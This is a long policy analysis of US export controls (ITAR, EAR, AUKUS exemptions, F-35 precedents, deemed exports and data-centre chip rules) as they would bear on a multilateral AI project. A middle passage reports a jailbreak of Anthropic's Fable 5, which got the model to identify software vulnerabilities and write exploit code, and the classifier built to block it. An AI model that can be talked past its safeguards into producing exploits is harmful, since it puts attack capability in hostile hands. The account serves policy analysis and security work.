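Changes to the Munitions List will affect how often anyone needs the exemption. Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026) describes a September rule that moved some uncrewed underwater vessels to the EAR. Vessels of up to 8,000 pounds stay in the relevant ITAR entry only if they are specially designed for navigation more advanced than following waypoints, holding position and avoiding collisions. Better autonomy can therefore keep a whole vessel under ITAR. The State Department also intends to review its controls on autonomous capabilities.

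### What Australia and Britain changed

Before 2024, Australia did not control transfers of strategic items wholly inside the country or wholly abroad, and its export law did not depend on the recipient's nationality. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 added controls on both kinds of transfer, including a version of the American deemed-export rule. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces first Pillar II signature project*, the new offences took effect on 1 March 2025. An Australian university may now need a permit before it shows controlled technology to a foreign researcher in its own laboratory. Australian academics objected that universities would have to monitor staff, students and visitors to an unprecedented degree. The government judged that licence-free military trade with the United States and Britain justified the added burden.

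Esau finds Britain's reforms harder to trace. The National Security Act 2023 let prosecutors charge veterans who train foreign militaries, and a bilateral agreement later made ITAR technical data "protected information" under that Act. Shortly before the American certification in August 2024, the Ministry of Defence changed its Form 680 procedure so that companies now need the British government's approval before they release ITAR-controlled material to a foreign entity, even inside Britain. That August, Britain also issued its own open general licence for trade with AUKUS countries.

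### Did AUKUS loosen American control?

Industry and some members of Congress had called ITAR a major obstacle to AUKUS and asked for a blanket exemption. Congress instead required Australia and Britain to adopt rules similar to ITAR, kept many items out of the exemption, and left the United States with the final say over authorised users. Esau argues that an ally cannot have both an exemption and an independent export policy. He thinks the arrangement could grow into a wider control system dominated by the United States if countries such as Japan, South Korea and Canada join.

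He also doubts that licences were the main obstacle to Pillar II. More than 90 per cent of American military goods and services for Australia go through government-to-government sales, which don't need ITAR licences. Much of the AI that the partners want comes from commercial companies and is more likely to fall under the EAR than ITAR. He expects changes to American classification and procurement practices to matter more.

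Supporters of the exemption can reply that it removed the need for many licences. The United States had been issuing about 3,800 a year for exports to Australia, and the State Department expected far fewer applications afterwards. The Star's *Australia, Britain, US drop defence trade barriers to propel AUKUS* (2024) quotes Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, calling the reform a "generational change". InnovationAus' *Australia hits AUKUS tech trade milestone* reports that Marles later said Australian companies had made more than $25 million in licence-free exports to Britain and the United States in under six months. But that figure measures exports under Australia's own new rules, so it is weak evidence of how much American technology reached Australia.

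Some evidence suggests that companies have underused the American exemption. In the State Department's three-month check, about 82 per cent of the licence requests were for transfers that the Excluded Technology List did not bar from the exemption. Some of those transfers would have failed another condition, such as the one on authorised users, but others may have qualified. In August 2026 the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026), a factsheet written jointly with the US Department of War, urged companies to use the exemptions instead of applying for licences by default.

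Esau is right about who holds the power, but Australia and Britain got a real benefit in exchange. An AI project with more members would struggle to repeat this bargain. Australia and Britain are two of America's closest allies and already shared intelligence with it, yet they needed almost three years after AUKUS was announced to qualify. Ten founding members would probably need new American legislation as well as changes to their own laws, and some might refuse to restrict their universities in this way.

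### The F-35 and its levels of membership

The F-35 fighter programme is a useful precedent for a project with several levels of membership. The United States led the programme and paid for most of it. Eight other countries joined the development phase, at levels that depended largely on how much they contributed.

| Level | Countries | Approximate contribution to development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | $2 billion |
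| 2 | Italy and the Netherlands | $1 billion and $800 million |
| 3 | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey | $110 million to $175 million each |

Britain had the most influence over the aircraft's requirements and more staff in the programme office than any other partner. Countries at Level 3 had little influence over the design, but their companies could compete for contracts. Israel and Singapore took part on separate terms.

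A country's level did not determine what technology it could receive. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, still needed export approval to work with foreign suppliers. In 2002 the State Department gave it a *global project authorisation*, which covered exchanges of certain unclassified technical data across the programme. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lists this kind of approval under comprehensive authorisations for NATO, Australia, Japan and Sweden. Companies still had to accept agreed terms, and more sensitive technology needed separate approval. An AI project could ask for a similar arrangement, with one authorisation for routine technical data and case-by-case decisions on the most sensitive weights.

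Britain found that even the highest level of partnership did not guarantee access to the F-35's software. It wanted to operate, maintain and upgrade its aircraft without needing American permission. In March 2006 Paul Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, told a Senate committee that Britain could not buy the F-35 without the necessary technology. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair agreed in May that Britain would have this "operational sovereignty", and Britain signed the agreement for the next phase in December. In 2009, however, an American programme official said that no partner would receive the source code and that the United States would update the software itself. Britain and Australia later shared a laboratory in Florida that prepares mission data, such as information on enemy radars, for their own aircraft.

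An AI project could divide access in the same way. A partner might supply data to adapt a model to its own needs while the United States kept the weights and training code. Britain's experience also suggests that a founding member should get a written promise of access before it pays, because it loses bargaining power once it has committed. Even a written promise from the President might leave unclear exactly which files the partner will receive.

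Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme shows how a leading country can expel a partner, and what this costs. Turkey planned to buy about 100 aircraft, and Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the programme. In July 2019, Turkey accepted delivery of the Russian S-400 air-defence system. American officials feared that the S-400 could collect information about the F-35, and the United States began removing Turkey from the programme that month. The aircraft it had built for Turkey stayed in the United States. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million moving production of the Turkish parts elsewhere.

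The United States could withhold aircraft, spare parts and software updates from Turkey, but it could not take back model weights from an expelled AI partner. A project might therefore delay transferring weights to a new founder until the other founders were confident that it would stay.

### ITAR's policy of denial and China

Under 22 CFR § 126.1, the State Department's policy is to deny exports of defence articles and services to certain countries. For China, Iran and North Korea, this covers almost everything under ITAR. The rules for some other countries include exceptions, such as Somalia, where the department can consider case by case applications to supply certain authorised forces. Mondaq reports that the department removed Ethiopia's entry in September 2026, after the Secretary of State decided in February to end the policy of denial for Ethiopia's security forces.

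Making the same change for China would be harder, because Congress has also restricted exports to it. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress suspended licences for Munitions List exports to China. To lift the suspension, the President must report to Congress either that China has made specified political reforms or that lifting it is in the national interest. Presidents used the national-interest provision for some satellite launches in the 1990s, so an exception is possible. But a President would have to defend sending China military technology, which would be much harder to justify for a frontier model than for a commercial satellite.

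Without such an exception, a multilateral AI project could not give Chinese members any technical data or defence services under ITAR. The exemptions for Canada and AUKUS would not help. An American company also needs approval before it proposes such a transfer, and must tell the State Department if it learns of one. American diplomats could still discuss China's membership despite the rule on proposals, but a company in the talks would have to be careful about what it offered.

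A small amount of military material could limit sharing across the whole project. Under the EAR, a foreign product with only a little controlled American content may be exempt from American control. Esau notes that ITAR has no such minimum, so one controlled component can bring an entire foreign-made system under ITAR. If an American laboratory added ITAR-controlled missile data to a shared training set, the project might not be allowed to share the resulting weights with China, even if nearly all the other data came from the public internet.

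China could still join work that involves no defence articles, although other American controls would apply, especially those on chips. If a project's members wanted to admit China later, they would have to keep ITAR data out of the shared model from the first training run, because developers have no reliable way to remove it from the weights afterwards.

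## Foreign staff and users of hosted models

Keeping ITAR data out of a shared model would not be enough to let everyone on a project work on it, because the deemed-export rules may require a laboratory to get a licence before its own foreign staff see other controlled information. Until 2026, American companies could generally assume that they needed no such licence for people who only used a model over a network. In June 2026 the US government treated such use as an export, and Anthropic shut off two models worldwide.

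### Whose nationality counts

The EAR count only a person's latest citizenship or permanent residency, so the order in which dual nationals acquired their citizenships can matter. Suppose an engineer was born Lebanese and later became French as well. BIS would treat her as French, so the rules for France would decide whether a colleague needed a licence to show her controlled source code. If she had been born French and later become Lebanese, the rules for Lebanon, which is in Country Group D:5, would apply instead. ITAR counts past and present citizenships as well as current permanent residency, so under ITAR she would be both French and Lebanese in either case.

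Place of birth does not count by itself under either set of rules. A woman born in Beijing to German diplomats counts as German if she has never held another citizenship or a foreign permanent residency. But most people born in China once held Chinese citizenship, so an employer with ITAR data has to ask about past citizenships, which a current passport may not show.

ITAR is more lenient once technical data has lawfully reached an employer abroad. Under 22 CFR § 126.18, a foreign company, government body or international organisation with approval to hold unclassified technical data can share it with regular employees of other nationalities without separate approval for each. The employer must guard against diversion, for example by screening staff for close ties to countries under the policy of denial. Nationality alone doesn't disqualify anyone, but regular travel to China or business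 relationships there might. The EAR have a comparable provision for foreign employers.

A Canadian who used to be a Chinese citizen might therefore get access to ITAR data more easily at a laboratory in London than at one in San Francisco, where the employer would have to apply for a licence that the State Department has a policy of refusing. Section 126.18 also covers international organisations, so it could help the headquarters of a project created by treaty if the headquarters were already approved to receive the data.

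### A laboratory with 100 staff

A hypothetical American laboratory has 100 employees from eight countries. Sixty are not foreign persons under export law because 48 are US citizens and 12 are permanent residents. The other 40 have work visas. Ten are British, six Canadian, six Indian, five French, five German, four Japanese and four Chinese. Two of the Canadians used to be Chinese citizens.

| What the laboratory wants to share with all its staff | Who needs a licence | Number |
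|---|---|---|
| An unpublished training method classed as EAR99 | Nobody, on grounds of nationality alone | 0 |
| Technology that needs an EAR licence for China but not for the other six foreign countries | Foreign persons whose most recent citizenship is Chinese | 4 |
| ITAR technical data | Every foreign person, unless an exemption applies | 40 |

Under ITAR, the laboratory would probably fail to get approval for six of the 40: the four Chinese employees and the two Canadians who used to be Chinese citizens. A Chinese citizen with American permanent residency would need no licence, so she could read missile data that the two Canadians could not.

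The difference between four people and 40 has a large effect on daily work. If five randomly chosen employees meet to discuss ITAR data, the probability that at least one of them needs approval is

1 − (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 93 per cent.

The figure is about 19 per cent for technology restricted only for China. A laboratory could handle such EAR restrictions by moving a few people to other work, but with ITAR data it would have to organise its teams around nationality.

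An employer could not avoid the problem by hiring only US citizens, because American employment law generally forbids rejecting permanent residents and refugees for their citizenship status.

Many companies and universities manage the problem with a *technology control plan*, which sets out in writing how they will keep controlled information from people not approved to see it. The plan lists the controlled items, the people who may see them and the person responsible for compliance. It also sets out physical and digital barriers, such as locked rooms, separate storage and access logs, and requires staff to attend briefings and sign an undertaking. Under 22 CFR § 126.13, submitting a plan can speed up the State Department's processing of an application when foreign nationals work at a security-cleared facility.

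The 100-person laboratory's plan might put the missile-diagnosis model in a separate code repository that only approved staff could open. Managers would also need to control less obvious routes, such as shared chat channels, recorded meetings and screens in an open-plan office. An internal coding assistant could be a particular problem because, if it can search every repository, it might include restricted code in its answer to any employee.

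A plan reduces the risk of an accidental release, but it doesn't replace a licence. Without a licence, a well-designed plan will keep the two former Chinese citizens out of controlled discussions more reliably, even if they are the laboratory's best experts on long training runs.

### Hosted access before June 2026

A foreign engineer who works on a model may see its code, weights and training methods, while a foreign customer who types questions into it usually sees only the answers. BIS long held that providing this kind of service was not an export.

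BIS set out this view in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the technology industry has relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In a passage that WilmerHale quotes, BIS reasoned that a company selling computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The same reasoning applied to cloud software, as long as the provider transferred no technology or source code.

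Suppose a Norwegian hydrologist uses a model hosted in Virginia to check her flood forecast. The weights stay in Virginia, and she learns nothing about how to build or run the model. On BIS's older view, the company hosting it has not exported the model by letting her use it. The company might still have exported controlled technology if the answer contained any.

This position would have made it easy to include outer members in a multilateral project through hosted access. A government could have used the project's best model without an American licence, as long as the project did not share the weights or source code.

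### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defending computer systems. About 200 firms had access through the programme that month, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

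Three days later, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to foreign persons anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

Is-informed letters are normally much narrower than the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The department keeps the letters private and often follows them with a public rule. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

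The government did not publish the letter at the time, and accounts differ on whether the order covered permanent residents. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order against "any foreign national", a phrase that ordinarily includes them. Mayer Brown refer to foreign persons, a legal term that excludes them. In the 100-person laboratory, the order would have cut off 40 people on the narrower reading and 52 on the broader one, if all 12 permanent residents were foreign citizens.

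Anthropic decided that it could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans. It left its other models running. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, and a payment card shows where a bank issued it, but neither shows citizenship, so a Brazilian student in Boston may look exactly like an American customer. Checking the passports of hundreds of millions of users would have been slow, and a system that caught 99.9 per cent of 100 million foreign users would still let in 100,000.

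Business customers made the task harder. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company's coding tools, internal software and automated agents may send requests to a model without an employee choosing that model. An American bank might therefore have given an Indian contractor access to Fable 5 without Anthropic seeing his name.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration feared that hostile actors could use such a jailbreak to misuse the models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cites unnamed sources who suggested that officials may have worried about a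 group linked to China, but it treats this as unconfirmed.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

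The company later tested other models on the same examples and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit. If these results are right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did little to deny them this particular capability, since a Chinese company already offered it.

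The results come from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial reason to minimise the problem. They also don't fully resolve the government's concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so a more complete jailbreak of the public version could have given anyone the hacking abilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. Officials who had just seen one bypass might reasonably have wanted time to check for others. The case for a short pause was stronger than the case for a rule based on nationality, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as easily.

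Just Security noted that some observers saw the order as part of an existing dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026 after the company insisted on limits to military use of its models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This doesn't establish a political motive, but a foreign government would find it hard to rule one out without seeing the evidence.

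### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use the model again. Fable 5 stayed under restriction. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first because its users were known organisations.

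This exemption depended on the user's employer, not the user's nationality. A British engineer could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in her employer's control software if she worked for an approved power company in Texas, but not if she worked for a British grid operator.

On the same day, OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners approved by the US government. The government had asked for the restriction without issuing an export-control letter. Informal pressure can therefore affect access even without a licence requirement.

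The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. According to The Next Web, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

In its own announcement, Anthropic promised designated officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that they could test both before release. It also said it would share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

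Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, and reported that it blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. When it blocked a Fable 5 user's request, Opus 4.8 would answer instead.

### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

Mayer Brown identify two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June. One is the section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging and foundational technologies, 50 U.S.C. § 4817. The other is § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which concerns foreign military intelligence.

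The section on emerging technologies helps the government because it lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls, expressly including by informing a person that a licence is required. But the power applies to technology that officials have identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. It is hard to see how a model released on 9 June could have gone through that process by 12 June, unless officials relied on an earlier and broader identification.

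Mayer Brown also questions whether a model is "technology". The statute defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using something else, such as the instructions for making a chip. The letter did not name any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. Even BIS's short-lived entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights, not the whole model.

Under the military-intelligence rule, BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain foreign intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern. But the rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, and the firm found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person in every country, whatever they wanted to do with the item.

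Both grounds also depend on treating use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown report that the letter classed remote access through an API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) as a "release" of technology. This contradicts BIS's three advisory opinions. A foreign customer who receives a list of bugs in her own code has seen neither the model's source code nor its weights. The government could reply that the danger comes from the model's output, and Mayer Brown suggest that BIS may have been trying to control only the models' offensive abilities. But an order limited to those abilities would not need to block harmless uses, such as a teacher in Madrid planning a lesson with Fable 5.

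The government's position was therefore much stronger for the weights than for ordinary hosted use. A letter forbidding Anthropic to send its weights to a foreign data centre would have resembled a traditional export control, but one forbidding it to answer foreigners' questions needed a new reading of the law. An agency can change its interpretation, but a sudden change is harder to defend when companies have followed its advisory opinions for so long.

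Mayer Brown suggest that, as a more orderly alternative, BIS could publish a temporary 0Y521 classification that applies to every developer once officials know which technical features concern them. Companies and foreign partners would then at least know in advance which models might need a licence, although the classification would not settle whether BIS can control remote access to those models.

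### The lawsuit that Legion LegalTech dropped

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act.

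That argument would have mattered because the Act largely exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge American agencies in court. A company can still claim that officials acted entirely outside their powers or violated the Constitution, but judges tend to be cautious about such claims in national-security cases.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. In *Spencer Fane's Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers said the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or a fair process. The dismissal left that question unanswered. A challenge to a future order could easily end the same way, because officials can lift a restriction before a judge rules on it, and a customer has little reason to keep paying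 lawyers once service is restored.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill that would give BIS clearer power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Its supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, but its wording is broader.

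The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network, from somewhere other than the item's location. The Secretary of Commerce would also have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. If BIS could show that a model or its weights were an item under its jurisdiction, the definition would probably cover someone in Paris sending prompts to a server in Virginia. It would also cover a French employee sending them from an office in California, because it depends on her nationality and on her being away from the server, not on whether she is outside the United States.

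The bill weakens the legal case for the June letter, because Congress would hardly need to grant a power that BIS already had. When the Senate version appeared in December 2025, Senator McCormick's office said in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that existing law "does not explicitly address" remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill. This evidence isn't proof, because legislators sometimes pass bills to clarify an existing power, and courts usually give little weight to bills that haven't become law.

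The Senate version went to the Banking Committee, and the Act had not become law by 18 November 2026. By then BIS had issued its own rule on remote access to chips. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add a different measure, the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the measure includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. Those provisions concern computing power, so passing them would not necessarily settle whether a foreigner's use of an American-hosted model is an export.

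### Allied users

The June order made no distinction between Britain and China. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. As Anthropic described the order, the institute's foreign staff would have needed a licence to continue, as would anyone in a Chinese military laboratory. BIS could have exempted close allies or announced that it would normally approve their applications, as it had planned to do for model weights in 2025.

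Officials may have made the requirement worldwide because a rule that exempted British users, for example, might have been easy to evade. A Chinese hacker can use a stolen British account, but he could use a stolen American account too. The worldwide requirement made more sense as an emergency measure than as a lasting policy towards allies.

The first restoration also favoured American organisations. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the US government to expand access to Mythos 5 for other Glasswing members, including international ones. The public version returned to users everywhere the next day, but foreign organisations that wanted the strongest cyber-defence tool had to wait for a further US government decision. Anthropic promised American officials early testing before future releases, although it hoped that the wider collaboration might become a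 template for international coordination.

A multilateral project could check its users far more easily than Anthropic could. It might serve a few hundred ministries, laboratories and infrastructure operators, each with a named administrator and a list of approved staff. The 26 June exemption suggests a workable legal model, in which the US government approves an organisation and the approval covers its foreign employees. Without such an arrangement, the project would have to sort every user by nationality, including those who work for member governments.

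Approval in advance would not protect members from another sudden order. If a Danish hospital used the project's hosted model to schedule operations, a letter to the American host could stop the service that evening. A founding member that held the weights on its own computers could physically keep running them, although it might lose updates and technical support. Members without the weights would have reason to ask for a guaranteed notice period and a fallback model. The United States might need to put the notice period into law, since a promise from one administration might not bind the Commerce Department under the next.

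## Controls on chips and data centres abroad

A founding member that holds a model's weights still needs chips to run them. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and the EAR can restrict where these chips go even when a factory in another country makes them. Since November 2026, the EAR have also restricted how foreign data centres can use the chips after installing them.

### Country groups and company headquarters

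Most advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and most servers containing them fall under 4A090. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends first on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and a country can be in several at once. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national-security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile-technology concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain friendlier countries that are eligible for some licence exceptions.

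Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that is not also in A:5 or A:6, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains. Israel is in both D:4 and A:6, so exporters do not need a licence merely because the chips are going there. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the licence requirement covered about 40 countries before November 2026 and has covered about 45 since.

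The chance of getting a licence also varies by country. The table combines the review policies in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) with the criteria in a National Law Review article (2026) for five newly added countries.

| Destination | Licence for advanced chips? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies such as Britain, Germany and Japan | Not because of the destination | Does not apply |
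| Countries in D:1 or D:4, but not in D:5, A:5 or A:6 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Yes, except for approved organisations | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for US-headquartered recipients | Case by case |
| China and Macau | Yes | Case by case for some less powerful chips, otherwise presumption of denial |
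| Other countries in D:5 | Yes | Presumption of denial |

A buyer's headquarters can matter as much as the destination in deciding whether an export needs a licence. In October 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended BIS's licence requirement to companies anywhere outside the United States if they, or their ultimate parent, have their headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Without this change, a Beijing company could have ordered chips through its Frankfurt office. That office's supplier now needs a licence to sell it a server that a German company can buy freely. A supplier to the German company's Shanghai branch would also need a licence, because the branch is in China.

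When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved this test to another section of the EAR, companies asked whether the test had lapsed. In June 2026 BIS confirmed that the test still applied because it predated the rule (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but it suspended this rule two months later. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. A project that checks its suppliers only against the names on the list could therefore find one of them unexpectedly restricted when the suspension ends.

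### The AI Diffusion Rule's three tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most comprehensive US attempt to rank countries by their access to AI chips. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, but its exceptions and quotas gave some countries much easier access than others. Commentators usually describe the result as three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
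|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 favoured destinations | No national cap for companies based and headquartered there, if they met the conditions |
| Second | Most other countries | A national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, with separate allowances for small orders and approved operators |
| Third | Macau and the countries in D:5 | Presumption of denial |

Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of 15,832, so a second-tier country's cap equalled about 50,000 H100s. A country that signed a suitable agreement with the United States could have doubled its cap.

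Small orders did not count towards the cap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. A university could therefore have bought a research cluster without using any of its country's quota.

Larger data centres could use the *validated end user* system, in which BIS approved an operator in advance instead of licensing each shipment. There were two kinds of approval:

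- *Universal* status was for companies headquartered in the first tier. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
- *National* status allowed a company to build in a particular country, with a separate quota that could reach about 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

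For example, an American cloud company with a million chips would have had to keep 500,000 in the United States and another 250,000 there or in other first-tier countries. It could have put up to 70,000 in Poland and divided the rest among other second-tier countries.

BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving it to countries and companies that accepted safety and security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A worldwide rule leaves fewer places than a rule aimed only at China where a buyer can order chips unnoticed and send them on. The caps would also have kept most of the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries.

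Allies and industry objected. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the second tier, including Poland and Portugal. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, complained that the United States was limiting some member states' access to chips and argued that selling to the whole Union was in America's own interest. Nvidia called the rule overreach and warned that it would weaken American competitiveness.

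The allies objected to having a cap at all, as well as to its size. Fifty thousand H100s over three years would have been plenty for most second-tier countries in early 2025, but a government planning a national data centre would still have depended on a quota set in Washington. If Germany and Poland had been equal members of a multilateral project, its organisers would have had to explain why only Poland had a cap.

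In May 2025, amid the protests described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The formal rescission in November 2026 removed the tiers, the caps and the special approvals for data centres, but kept BIS's older, more general validated end user programme.

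### The November 2026 rule

According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as sales to China fell. Some of those chips may have gone on to China, but companies could also keep them in Southeast Asia and, apparently within the law, rent their computing power to Chinese customers that couldn't legally buy them.

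In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule.

#### The 12 million TPP threshold

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. The requirement applies in every foreign country, including close allies, and also covers servers and related software and technology. BIS will decide applications case by case.

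To find a chip's TPP, BIS doubles its peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, counted in trillions, and multiplies the result by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's rating for the H100 works out at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with each multiply-accumulate counted as two. Its TPP is therefore

1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

and the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold is

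12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

So 758 H100s would exceed it. National Law Review gives similar conversions for newer chips.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low threshold for training a frontier model. At 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> training operations at which ECCN 4E091 would have controlled a model's weights. But the same chips could fine-tune an existing model or run one for many users. The rule's preamble mentions running advanced models as well as training them, which may explain the low figure.

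BIS adds together the access provided through *linked data centres*, which share computing work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing the chips among several buildings. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, are exempt, but the supplier must report the arrangement and the system must not generate new content.

#### What a chip supplier has to know

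BIS expects a supplier to obtain the results of a data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before selling.

This is a substantial burden for an ordinary cloud company with thousands of customers, some of whom resell their computing power. It would be lighter for a multilateral project, which should know who its members are. Monitoring what members do with the project's computers would be harder. This matters because, as Holland & Knight explain, a customer from an unrestricted country can also bring a data centre under the rule by training models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country.

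#### Duties after the chips arrive

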